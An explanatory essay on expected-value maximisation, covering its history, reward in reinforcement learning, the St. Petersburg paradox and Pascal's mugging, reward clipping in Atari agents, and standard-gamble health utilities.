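# Expected-value maximisation and reward: how reward-based agents weigh probability and goodness

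## Expected value, utility and reward: the background

Expected-value maximisation is a rule for choosing between options whose results are uncertain. For each option, the chooser gives every possible result a number for how good or bad it is, multiplies each number by the probability of that result and adds up the products. The chooser then takes the option with the largest total. Economists and philosophers use the rule as a standard of rational choice. Engineers use it in reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can on average.

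Arnauld and Nicole, two theologians of the Port-Royal abbey in France, stated an early form of the rule in the last chapter of their *Logic, or the Art of Thinking* (1662), better known as the *Port-Royal Logic*. They argued that to decide what to do, one has to weigh a good or a harm together with its probability. They complained that people look only at the size of what they hope for or fear. A princess who had heard of a ceiling crushing some people would not enter a house until someone had inspected it. Lottery players think of winning twenty thousand crowns for one, and forget that losing may be thirty thousand times more probable than winning.

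They illustrated the point with a game in which ten players put in a crown each and one of them takes the pot. A player stands to win nine crowns and lose only one, but losing is nine times as probable as winning. In modern notation, the expected gain is 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, so the game is fair. If the organiser keeps a tenth of the pot, as lottery operators then usually did, the winner gains only eight crowns. The expected gain is then 0.1 × 8 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.1, so each player loses a tenth of a crown on average.

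Mathematicians had priced gambles in this way a few years earlier. Moscati's *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* gives Christiaan Huygens's example from 1657, in which one person hides three shillings in one hand and seven in the other, and the chance to pick a hand is worth five shillings. Arnauld and Nicole applied the same arithmetic to life and death. They wrote that fear should be proportional to the probability of a harm as well as to its size, so anyone who trembles at thunder for fear of being killed by lightning is too afraid, since lightning kills at most one person in two million. They made one exception, holding that salvation is an infinite good and that the slightest help towards it is worth more than everything in the world combined.

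In general form, suppose that an option can lead to outcomes 1 to *n*, where an outcome is one complete way things may turn out after the choice. If outcome *i* has probability *pᵢ* and the number *vᵢ*, then

expected value = *p₁v₁* + *p₂v₂* + … + *pₙvₙ*

Decision theorists call the numbers utilities when they use them to rank options by this average. A utility need not equal a sum of money. They call any option with stated probabilities a lottery. In one of Moscati's examples, a ticket costs five euros and gives one chance in 10,000 of a holiday in Greece. The buyer assigns a utility of 60,000 to the holiday and −7 to the loss of five euros, so the ticket's expected utility is about 6 − 7 = −1. The probabilities may be known, as here, or may only express how strongly the chooser believes that something will happen.

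The formula can also be used as a norm for what people should choose or as a description of what they do choose, and it can fail in one use without failing in the other. If keeping the five euros counts as 0, the norm is not to buy the ticket, and the prediction is that people will not buy it. Moscati points out that someone may accept the norm and buy the ticket anyway.

### Why the order of outcomes is not enough

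A delivery robot can reach a customer by two routes. On the short route, it has a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of breaking down. Arriving this way is worth 10 and breaking down is worth −20. The long route is slower but certain to succeed, and is worth 6. The short route has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, so the robot should take it. If breaking down were worth −40 instead, the short route's expected value would fall to 9 − 4 = 5, and the robot should take the long route.

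| Number for a breakdown | Short route | Long route | Better choice | Breakdown risk at which the routes tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 7 | 6 | short | 13.3% |
| −30 | 6 | 6 | either | 10% |
| −40 | 5 | 6 | long | 8% |

A quick arrival is still best, a slow arrival second and a breakdown worst, but the size of the gap between a breakdown and the other outcomes has changed. The order alone isn't enough to decide which way the robot should go. The last column shows the highest breakdown risk worth accepting for a quick arrival, which is 13.3% if a breakdown is scored −20 and 8% if it is scored −40.

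In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) classified scales by how freely they can be renumbered without losing information. On an ordinal scale, the numbers show only order. His example was the hardness of minerals, where three minerals could be numbered 1, 2 and 300 just as well as 1, 2 and 3. An average of such numbers depends on which numbering is chosen, so strictly it has no meaning. Stevens did not want to ban averages of ranks, which psychologists computed routinely and often to good effect, but he warned that they mislead to the extent that the steps between ranks are unequal. The robot's steps are very unequal, and an error in one of them is enough to send it down the wrong street.

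Expected value needs at least an interval scale, on which differences can be compared but the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Celsius temperatures can be converted to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, and a rise of 10 °C is still twice a rise of 5 °C after the conversion, although it makes no sense to call 20 °C twice as hot as 10 °C. The same kind of conversion works for utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states that if *u* represents someone's preferences over lotteries, so does *a* × *u* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*. Doubling all the robot's original numbers and adding 100 gives the short route 114 and the long one 112, so the short route is still the better choice. The conversion also preserves the ratio between differences. A quick arrival beats a slow one by 4 and a breakdown by 30, and 4/30 is the 13.3% in the table.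 This ratio is the meaningful information in the three numbers, and changing −20 to −40 changes it to 4/50.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that a person's choices between lotteries supply such ratios, provided the choices obey certain axioms. A ranking of outcomes alone does not supply them. Even with these ratios, adding two people's utilities together would require some further reason to think their units are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who rank three holidays alike and have the same preferences among all lotteries over them. One may consider the best holiday a dream come true, while the other considers it the least bad of three poor options. Their utilities can still be identical, because each person's scale has its own zero and unit.

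### The reward-based agent

The robot made one choice and got one result, but most systems that engineers train with reward make many choices in a row. The standard model of their situation is the Markov decision process. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function, a discount factor and a probability for each starting state.

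A run goes as follows. The agent, which is the program that makes the choices, is in some state *s*, such as a street corner. It takes an action *a*, such as turning left. The transition probabilities *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) then determine how likely each next state *s′* is, and the agent receives a reward, a single number, for the step. The cycle repeats until the run ends. A policy, written π, is the rule that fixes what the agent does in each state, or with what probability it does each thing. The whole sequence of states and actions is the history of the run, also called its trajectory. (Where the agent cannot see the state directly, the history contains its observations instead.)

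The return is the sum of the rewards over the run, usually with later ones weighted less:

*G* = *r₀* + γ*r₁* + γ²*r₂* + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives two reasons for using it. First, it keeps the sum finite when a run might never end, as long as γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. Second, it favours getting rewards sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. One can also interpret 1 − γ as the chance that the run ends at each step.

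The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Written out over all possible histories *h*,

expected return of π = Σ *P*(*h* | π) × *G*(*h*)

This is the formula for expected value, where each outcome is a whole history and the number assigned to it is its return. Murphy therefore classes the task as a case of maximising expected utility. The value function *V*(*s*) is the expected return when the agent starts in state *s* and follows its policy.

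Garrido-Merchán has an example small enough to do by hand. A corridor has three cells, left, middle and right. A step to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering the right-hand cell earns a reward of 1 and ends the matter, and γ is 0.9. From the middle cell the agent either succeeds at once or finds itself in the middle again one step later, so

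*V*(middle) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × *V*(middle)

which gives 0.8/0.82, or about 0.976. The same reasoning gives about 0.857 for the left-hand cell. An agent that keeps trying is certain to arrive in the end from either cell, and without discounting both values would be exactly 1. The whole shortfall comes from weighting late arrivals less.

Probability and goodness enter this model in different places. The probability of a history is the product of the transition probabilities along it and the probabilities with which the policy picks its actions. The transition probabilities are facts about the world, and the agent can be mistaken about them. Usually it does not know them and learns from samples. If a breakdown happens in one run out of ten, it has a weight of one tenth in the average return, without anyone programming in the 10% figure. Goodness enters through the reward function and the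 discount factor, which sets how much the timing of a reward matters. If the reward function assigns −20 to a breakdown, the robot cannot learn from driving that a breakdown is worth −40.

Summing over steps also makes the zero of the scale matter, which it did not for a single choice. Suppose the short route takes two steps, whether or not the robot breaks down, and the long route takes four. With the original numbers and no discounting, the short route wins by 7 to 6. Adding 1 to the reward for every step shifts the zero, and the long route then wins by 10 to 9 because it collects the extra reward four times instead of twice. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) proved more generally, in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, that where a sum of rewards represents a set of preferences over histories, only the unit of reward can be chosen freely. The title refers to the computer scientist Richard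 Sutton's conjecture that every goal can be represented by such a sum. Reward therefore behaves like what Stevens called a ratio scale, as length and weight do, and whoever sets it has to decide what gets a reward of zero.

### Whose preference a reward stands for

A reward of −20 for a breakdown can represent the agent's own preference, the designer's preference or what is good.

In decision theory, a utility normally reflects the agent's own preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains desirability as desirability according to the agent in question, so −20 would be correct if it fitted the choices the robot is disposed to make, whatever anyone else thought of them. There is dispute over whether utilities do more than describe such choices, and Moscati asks whether they correspond to anything in a decision maker's mind or are useful fictions. Reward shapes a trained system's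 policy, but the finished system's preferences may not be proportional to the rewards, and its choices may not fit any utilities at all.

In engineering practice, a designer usually writes the reward to express the designer's own preference. Bowling and colleagues call goals "subjective" when the agent doing the maximising holds the preference, and "objective" when a designer holds it on the agent's behalf. "Objective" here means only that the goal comes from outside the agent. When the goal is objective in this sense, the reward can misstate the designer's preference. If a delivery firm would gladly accept slower deliveries to avoid a 10% risk of breakdown but enters −20 anyway, it has misstated its preference, and the robot will still take the short route.

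The firm may also state its preference accurately but be wrong about what is good. Perhaps −20 covers the repair bill, but the broken robot also blocks a ramp that people in wheelchairs need, and the outcome is twice as bad once the harm to them is counted. Philosophers call the relation of one outcome being better than another "betterness", to distinguish it from preference. The formula works the same way on all three sets of numbers, so a correct calculation is no evidence that the right set was used.

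Whichever set it is, choosing by expected return takes the following for granted about how goodness can be measured:

- All goods and ills lie on one scale, so that enough quick deliveries can make up for a wrecked robot or an injured passer-by.
- Differences on the scale have a meaning, and not only the order.
- No outcome is infinitely good or infinitely bad.
- Probability counts in proportion, so that halving the chance of a harm halves its weight.
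- Goodness adds up over time, and the worth of a run is the sum of what its steps are worth, with or without a discount.
- Where a choice affects several people, their gains and losses share a unit and add up as well.

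## The St. Petersburg game: amounts, goodness and enormous prizes

In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss *n*, the player wins 2ⁿ ducats: 2 for heads at once, 4 for tails and then heads, 8 if it takes three tosses. The chance that the first head comes on toss *n* is 1/2ⁿ, so

expected prize = ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

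Each further possible toss adds another ducat to the expected winnings, so they grow without limit. Someone who maximises expected winnings should therefore pay any finite price for a single game, although three games in four pay 4 ducats or less. The expected winnings are infinite even though every prize is finite, whereas Arnauld and Nicole had to assume an infinite good, salvation, to get an infinite value.

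In 1713, the Basel mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli posed the problem to his French colleague Montmort, using a die instead of a coin. Their letters are in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013). Montmort replied that the problem was not difficult and only required summing a series. When Bernoulli pressed him, he asked for more time, "because I am absent-minded and lazy". He never did the sum, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*.

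### The worth of a ducat

Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, sent Nicolas Bernoulli an answer in 1728. He wrote that mathematicians value money in proportion to its quantity, while sensible people value it by the use they can make of it. He replaced the die with a coin and let the prizes start at 1, so they are half the size of those above. He assumed that sums beyond 2²⁴ coins, about 17 million, give no further pleasure. The first 24 tosses then contribute ½ each, all later tosses together contribute 1, and the game is worth 13 coins. Cramer conceded that a flat ceiling was not quite right, because 100 million gives more pleasure than 10 million, though not ten times more. He therefore also tried measuring pleasure by the square root of the amount, which makes the game worth the same as a sure 2.9 coins.

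Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolas's cousin, reached a similar answer independently. The academy in St. Petersburg published it in 1738, which gave the game its name. The English translation is *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954). Bernoulli begins with a very poor man who has a lottery ticket that pays either nothing or 20,000 ducats, with equal probability. The man would do well to sell it for 9,000 ducats, and a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. To explain the difference, Bernoulli proposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has, or d*U* = *b* d*x*/*x*, which makes utility a logarithm of wealth. By this formula, the ticket is worth about 1,300 ducats to someone who owns 100, and about 9,950 to someone who owns a million.

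Economists call this pattern diminishing marginal utility: each extra ducat adds something, but less than the one before. To apply it to the game, take a player with no other wealth. A prize of 2ⁿ has utility ln 2ⁿ, or *n* × ln 2, so

expected utility = ln 2 × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + …) = 2 × ln 2 = ln 4

The sum in brackets is the average number of tosses it takes to get a head, which is 2. The game is therefore exactly as good as a sure 4 ducats. Bernoulli's prizes were half as large, and he valued the game at 2 ducats for a player who owns nothing, about 3 for one who owns ten ducats, 4 for one who owns a hundred and 6 for one who owns a thousand. The player with nothing is an idealisation, because Bernoulli counted earning power as wealth. A beggar who would not give up begging for less than 100 ducats counts as already owning 100.

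None of this undermines the rule of multiplying by probabilities and adding up. The mistake was to put amounts of money into it as if they measured goodness. Anyone who counts years of life, parcels delivered or points scored can make the same mistake. A reward of 1 per parcel, for example, implies that the hundredth parcel of the day is as good as the first, which may be true, but somebody has to judge whether it is. The logarithm doesn't always measure the goodness of money correctly either. Bernoulli mentioned a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom. The second 2,000 are worth more to him than they would be to a poorer man outside.

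### Menger's larger prizes

Logarithmic utility makes the expected utility of the original game finite only because the prizes grow slowly enough. The Austrian mathematician Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that larger prizes can make it infinite again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with prizes of 10² dollars, then 10⁴, 10⁸, 10¹⁶ and so on. If utility is the base-10 logarithm of the prize, these prizes have utilities of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the expected utility is again 1 + 1 + 1 + ….

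The recipe works for any utility function that grows without limit. In the economist Kenneth Arrow's summary, quoted in *Menger 1934 revisited* (Peters, 2011), for every *n* there is some amount *xₙ* with a utility of 2ⁿ, so the game can offer *xₙ* when the first head comes on toss *n*. Logarithms and square roots grow more and more slowly, but they eventually pass any given number, so they are unbounded. A utility function is bounded above if there is some number that no outcome's utility exceeds. Cramer's first proposal was bounded in this sense, but his second was not. According to *Unexplored Dimensions*, Menger concluded that utility must have an upper bound to keep such games from causing trouble.

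Peters thinks Menger made a mathematical error. Menger added up the expected gain in utility but left out the price of the ticket. The price matters because a logarithm falls to minus infinity as wealth approaches zero, so a player with logarithmic utility will refuse any price that might leave him with nothing, however good the prizes are. Peters is right that this limits what the player would pay, but at any price below that limit the game still has infinite expected utility.

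Infinite expected utilities make it hard to compare games as well as to price tickets. The philosopher Mark Colyvan devised the Petrograd game, in which every prize is worth one unit of utility more than the corresponding prize in the St. Petersburg game. The Petrograd game is plainly better, but both games have infinite expected utility, so expected-utility maximisation cannot rank it higher. The continuity axiom would exclude infinite expected utilities, but whether to accept that axiom for these games is disputed.

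A common reaction is that no bank could pay such prizes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a reply from the philosopher Alan Hájek and the psychologist Michael Smithson. Even if the player doubts the bank's promise, the expected utility is infinite as long as they give the promise any probability above zero, because a small fraction of infinity is infinity.

### Pascal's mugging and the devil's deals

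The philosopher Nick Bostrom showed in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) that finite promises are enough to cause the problem. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him a much larger reward tomorrow. Pascal does not believe him, so the mugger raises the offer. Suppose he promises 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life, and Pascal gives this one chance in 10 quadrillion of being true. The expected gain is 100 happy days, which is more than the wallet is worth. Pascal can keep his wallet if his confidence falls at least as fast as the promises grow, but the rule of expected value does not require this.

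Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that every alternative to expected-value maximisation has a comparable problem. In their story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on.

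| Deal | Years of happy life | Probability | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 9.99 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 | 99.8 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 | 997 |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | less than 1 in 10²¹ | more than 10⁴⁹’⁰⁰⁰ |

Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and reduces its probability by a thousandth. Refusing any one of them seems foolish, but someone who accepts them all gives up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die immediately.

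Suppose a large enough increase in payoff can always make up for a slight drop in probability. Then, starting from a sure payoff, we can build a sequence of options, each slightly less likely to pay than the one before but better overall, until the probability is arbitrarily low. If betterness is also transitive, meaning that when A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C, the last option is better than the first. So either a tiny chance of something vast enough beats any sure good, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness, or some slight drop in probability is too much for any prize to make up for, which they call timidity, or betterness is not transitive. They largely set aside the third possibility.

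An expected-value maximiser's choice depends entirely on whether value is bounded. If it is unbounded, then for any sure good and any probability *p* there is an outcome more than 1/*p* times as good, and a chance *p* of that outcome has higher expected value than the sure good. If it is bounded, some of the devil's deals are bad, because the next prize is hardly better than the last.

### The price of each way out

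A bound on value stops both the mugger and the devil, but it also affects choices where no probability is tiny. Suppose that ten billion years of happy life are already close to the maximum value. Beckstead and Thomas compare two gambles on a fair coin. One gives 10¹⁰ years of happiness on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives 10⁸⁰ years of happiness on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The extra years add so little value this close to the bound that the extra second of misery can outweigh them, making the first gamble better.

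If the bound applies to the total good in the world, it also makes local choices depend on remote facts. If life has gone wonderfully in enough distant galaxies, the total is near its maximum, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty adds almost nothing. A bound can even favour policies that are unlikely to do any good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a Utopia whose records show a happy past, though its historians cannot quite rule out forgery. The citizens can choose a policy that modestly benefits everyone alive if the records are true, or one that benefits only a few people if the records are false. With a bound, the second policy may be better, because in the unlikely case of a miserable past there is still room for improvement. This weakens the main reason for adopting a bound, which was to keep improbable possibilities from determining what to do.

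Ignoring very small probabilities is the oldest alternative. It would defeat the mugger's argument, as a *Summary* of Petra Kosonen's working paper *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* notes. Nicolas Bernoulli preferred it to Cramer's solution. He wrote that people refuse to pay 20 coins for the game because they regard winning more than that as impossible, whatever they think about the pleasures of great wealth. But he could not say which probabilities should count as zero, since there is no more reason to ignore a probability of 1/100 than one of 1/99. Cramer replied that he could find out how much money would be enough for him by asking himself, but that nobody could ever fix the point at which a probability becomes zero.

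In 1777, the Comte de Buffon proposed disregarding any probability of about 1 in 10,000 or less. He chose that level because mortality tables gave it as the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the day, which such a man disregards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that every order of a shuffled pack of cards is far less probable than this, yet every shuffle produces one of them. A more careful version ignores only the extreme ends of the range of results. Even then, Beckstead and Thomas note, a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives that is just below the threshold is no better than a chance of creating one life that is just above it.

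Someone who takes the remaining option and accepts the gambles can construct a St. Petersburg game that is better than any of its possible prizes. However much they won, they would gladly give it up to play again. Beckstead and Thomas also prove, with a few weak assumptions, that such a person must prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good for sure, as in Pascal's original wager.

### Wilkinson's defence and Russell's reply

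The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson accepts the gambles, a view he calls fanaticism. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) sets out the argument that Wilkinson considers his best. It assumes that known facts about remote places and times make no difference to which of two options is better. If fanaticism is false, some risky option is no better than a safe one. Wilkinson shows that, for a suitable pair, adding the same uncertain amount of background value to both can make the risky option stochastically dominate the safe one, meaning that it is at least as likely to reach any given level of goodness and more likely to reach some. The risky option is then better.

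Suppose the background is how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley, about which archaeologists still have much to learn. An agent who is uncertain about this should take the risky option. Once the agent knows, the risky option is no better than the safe one, whatever the archaeologists have found. So the agent knows in advance what it would conclude after years of research, but must conclude something else until then. Wilkinson thinks this is more absurd than fanaticism.

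Russell replies that fanaticism has the same defect. Wilkinson's argument relies on Negative Reflection, the principle that if one option is not better than another given any possible answer to some question, it is not better before the answer is known. If the second of two separate St. Petersburg games has slightly higher prizes, it is better than the first. But playing it yields a finite prize, and the unplayed first game is better than any finite prize. The second game is therefore not better given any of its results, even though it is better beforehand. This violates Negative Reflection, so Wilkinson's premises contradict one another and cannot establish his conclusion.

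Russell uses a similar construction against the complaint about distant galaxies. That complaint relies on separability, the principle that adding the same distant prospect to two options never changes which is better. Let *W* be a lottery that creates 2, 4, 8, … happy lives with the usual probabilities, and let *X* and *Y* each create 1, 3, 7, … with the same probabilities. *W* is better than either, so by separability two copies of *W*, one here and one far away, are better than *X* here and *Y* there. But one extra coin flip can link the outcomes so that on heads, *X* creates one life and *Y* creates one less than twice what *W* does, and on tails they swap. *X* and *Y* each still have the right probabilities, and together they always create exactly twice what *W* does. Separability therefore implies that two copies of *W* are better than something that is always equally good.

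Neither result refutes fanaticism. Weaker versions of both principles, limited to cases with finitely many possibilities, are consistent with it and can even support it. Russell regards every remaining position as strange and does not choose between them. Still, the replies remove much of the case for unbounded value, since maximising a bounded utility is compatible with Negative Reflection, and some forms of it are also compatible with separability.

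### The bound on discounted return

Standard reinforcement learning usually puts a bound on value without any argument of this kind. If no reward exceeds 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the return can be at most

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100

If an agent's return can never exceed 100, its average return cannot exceed 100 either, so no policy has an infinite expected return. A mugger with one chance in 10 quadrillion of keeping his word can therefore add almost nothing to the agent's expected return, whatever he promises.

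Discounting alone would not guarantee a finite expected return. If each toss of the coin takes one step, the prize arrives after the last toss, and the discount factor is 0.99, a prize of 2ⁿ contributes 0.99ⁿ to the expected return, and the whole game is worth 99. With prizes of 3ⁿ, the contributions are 1.485ⁿ, and their sum is infinite. Menger's method of making the prizes grow faster therefore gives an infinite expected value under discounting, just as it does under logarithmic utility. It fails only when the rewards themselves have a limit.

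This bound on returns has the drawback that Beckstead and Thomas describe. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that earns 1 at every step for 500 steps has a return of 99.3, and continuing forever would add only 0.7. The agent will therefore choose 500 good steps for certain over a 99% chance of an endless run of them, which is worth 99. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 lifts the maximum return to 1,000, so the same problem arises only with longer runs. The bound comes from a decision about how much delay should matter, which doesn't require judging later successes to be less good in themselves.

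### Clipped scores in Atari games

Engineers have also limited the size of individual rewards, to make training easier. In 2013 and 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind presented DQN, a network that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image. Some games award points in ones and others in hundreds or thousands, which made it hard to use the same training settings for all of them. The team therefore replaced every gain in score with 1 and every loss with −1, and left zeros unchanged. This practice, called reward clipping, kept the learning updates similar in size across games. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that the agent could no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones.

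In Ms. Pac-Man, a dot is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200, but after clipping each gives a reward of 1. Five dots then give five times the reward of one ghost, although a 200-point ghost is worth four times as many points as the five dots. Dividing all the scores in a game by the same number would have been harmless, because the ratios between rewards would have stayed the same. Clipping changed those ratios, so DQN learned to maximise a discounted count of scoring events, minus a count of losses, while its designers judged it by the actual score.

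Later agents learned without clipped rewards. In 2016 Hado van Hasselt and colleagues, also at DeepMind, introduced Pop-Art, a method that rescales the learning targets during training and adjusts the network's output layer to compensate, which preserves the relative sizes of rewards. DeepMind reported that an agent trained this way chased ghosts, which its predecessor trained on clipped rewards had not done. In 2018 Tobias Pohlen and colleagues left the rewards unchanged and instead compressed the agent's estimates of future return with a function close to a square root, a method that the Atari agents R2D2 and Agent57 later used. This compression does not change the best policy in a game without chance. When outcomes are random, it can make the agent somewhat risk-averse, because the agent then averages something like the square roots of its returns, much as Cramer had done with coins.

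## The standard gamble: measuring how good or bad a health state is

Bernoulli and Cramer each proposed a formula for how the goodness of money grows with its amount. Nobody has such a formula for how bad it is to live with seizures or the effects of a stroke, so health economists ask people. One of their main methods is the standard gamble. The respondent imagines choosing between living in a health state for certain and having a treatment that gives them full health with probability *p* and otherwise kills them. The interviewer varies *p* until the respondent finds the two options equally good. That value of *p*, called the indifference point, is the utility of the health state.

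To see why, give full health the number 1 and death the number 0. If the health state is exactly as good as the treatment, then

*u*(state) = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

Someone who would demand a 90% chance of a cure before risking the treatment therefore gives the state a utility of 0.9, while someone who would settle for 40% gives it 0.4. Health economists multiply these utilities by time to get quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), so ten years in a state with a utility of 0.4 count as four years of full health. They compare treatments by their cost per QALY.

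### A decision about seizures

In *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, Robinson, Breckons and colleagues (2025) applied the method to seizures caused by gliomas, a type of brain tumour. They surveyed 302 members of the British public. Each respondent read descriptions of life with seizures, including the worry and isolation they can bring, and compared ten years of that life with a gamble. The gamble gave either ten years of perfect health or a painless death within a week. The survey listed eleven versions of the gamble, with the risk of death falling from 100% to 0% in steps of ten percentage points.

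The mean utility was 0.504 for a state with one seizure a year, during which the person stays aware, and 0.337 for a state with at least one seizure a week, during which awareness is impaired. Taken literally, the first figure means that the average respondent would accept a nearly even chance of dying within a week to escape the milder state. People who have seizures might be less willing to take that risk. Robinson and colleagues hoped to ask 100 people with experience of seizures, but only eight completed the survey. Morimoto and Fukui (2007), in *Utilities Measured by Rating Scale, Time Trade-off, and Standard Gamble*, reviewed 164 articles and found that patients with a disease gave it higher utilities than healthy volunteers did.

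Suppose a patient with weekly seizures does hold exactly these two values and can choose between two treatments. A drug has a 60% chance of reducing the seizures to one a year and otherwise does nothing. An operation has a 50% chance of restoring full health, a 20% chance of changing nothing and a 30% chance of killing the patient.

drug: 0.6 × 0.504 + 0.4 × 0.337 = 0.437

operation: 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.337 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.567

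This patient should have the operation. Another patient may find seizures much easier to live with and give the two states values of 0.9 and 0.8. The drug is then worth 0.86 and the operation 0.66. Both patients rank the four outcomes in the same order and face the same risks, but they should choose different treatments.

### States worse than death

Some people judge certain health states to be worse than death. In the standard gamble, such a person would accept the treatment even if it had no chance of success, as *Developing a Valuation Function for the Preference-Based Multiple Sclerosis Index* points out. The interviewer then has to change the question. *Use of Bayesian methods to model the SF-6D health state preference based data* describes the usual version, in which the respondent chooses between certain death and a gamble that gives full health with probability *p* and the bad state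 otherwise. At the indifference point,

0 = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × *u*(state), so *u*(state) = −*p*/(1 − *p*)

A respondent who needs an 80% chance of full health before preferring the gamble to death gives the state a utility of −0.8/0.2 = −4. As this probability, *p*, approaches 1, the utility falls quickly and without limit. Since a few very low values can dominate an average, researchers usually set a lower limit of −1, which *The QALY is ableist* calls rather arbitrary. One common way to do this is to record −*p* instead of −*p*/(1 − *p*).

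| Chance of full health needed to accept the gamble | Utility by the formula | Utility by the convention |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.25 | −0.2 |
| 50% | −1 | −0.5 |
| 80% | −4 | −0.8 |
| 95% | −19 | −0.95 |

Like the clipping of Atari scores, the convention keeps the numbers manageable by changing their ratios, which can reverse a decision. Suppose the respondent who gave 80% will die without an emergency treatment that has a 60% chance of full recovery and a 40% chance of leaving them in the bad state. If the bad state has a utility of −4, the treatment is worth 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, which is worse than death. If it has a utility of −0.8, the treatment is worth 0.6 − 0.32 = 0.28, so the calculation favours treatment even though the respondent has already said that a 60% chance of recovery is not enough.

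Even the average value of a state below zero is hard to establish. EQ-5D, a widely used health questionnaire, describes health in five dimensions, such as mobility and pain. Two studies asked members of the public how many years of life they would give up to avoid the worst level on all five. According to *An Exploratory Study to Test the Impact on Three “Bolt-On” Items to the EQ-5D*, the average value of that state was −0.54 in the older study and −0.02 in the newer one.

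### The four axioms

The formula for the standard gamble assumes that the respondent maximises expected utility. This is true only if the respondent's preferences satisfy the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, used Lean, a program that checks proofs, to verify a version of their theorem that has four axioms.

Completeness requires the patient to judge, for any two options, either that one is better or that they are equally good. Li calls this an idealisation, since people sometimes find options hard to compare. A patient who cannot say whether blindness would be worse than constant pain has no indifference point to report.

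Transitivity requires that a patient who prefers the drug to the operation, and the operation to no treatment, also prefers the drug to no treatment. Li gives the standard reason, which is that someone with circular preferences would accept a series of trades that each looked like an improvement and end up worse off than at the start.

If a patient prefers full health to weekly seizures, and weekly seizures to death, continuity requires that the patient prefer the risky treatment to the seizures at some chance of a cure below 1, and prefer the seizures at some chance above 0. A patient who would not accept any risk of death to get rid of a lifelong headache violates this axiom. This patient's indifference point is 1, which gives the headache the same utility as full health even though the patient prefers full health, and no finite utility for death can represent these preferences.

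Independence says that mixing two options with the same third option never changes which is better. Suppose the patient prefers the drug to the operation, but there is a 30% chance that the hospital will close and provide neither. The patient should still ask for the drug. If the hospital closes, the request makes no difference, and if it stays open, the patient faces the original choice. In symbols, if *L* is better than *M*, then for any lottery *N* and any probability *q* above 0,

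*q* × *L* + (1 − *q*) × *N* is better than *q* × *M* + (1 − *q*) × *N*

and if *L* and *M* are equally good, the two mixtures are too. Li describes independence as often the most controversial axiom, and the economist Maurice Allais devised well-known choices in which many people violate it.

The theorem is that if a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms, some function *u* assigns each outcome a number so that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. Conversely, the preferences of anyone who maximises the expected value of some *u* satisfy the axioms.

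### Calibrating every outcome between the best and the worst

The proof uses a standard gamble to measure every outcome. If there are finitely many outcomes, completeness and transitivity let us rank them from worst to best. We assign 0 to the worst and 1 to the best. In the seizure example, the worst outcome is death and the best is full health.

Independence implies that a gamble between full health and death gets better as the chance of full health rises. Continuity implies that each outcome between the two is exactly as good as one of these gambles. Only one gamble can match, because any other has a different chance of full health and so is better or worse. The chance of full health in the matching gamble is the outcome's utility.

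By independence, we can replace each outcome of a treatment with its matching gamble without making the treatment better or worse. The drug gave the first seizure patient a 60% chance of yearly seizures and a 40% chance of weekly ones. Yearly seizures are as good as a 50.4% chance of full health, and weekly seizures are as good as a 33.7% chance. After the replacement, the patient has a 0.6 × 0.504 + 0.4 × 0.337 = 43.7% chance of full health and otherwise dies. In the same way, the operation becomes a 56.7% chance of full health. The two treatments now differ only in the chance of full health, so the operation is better.

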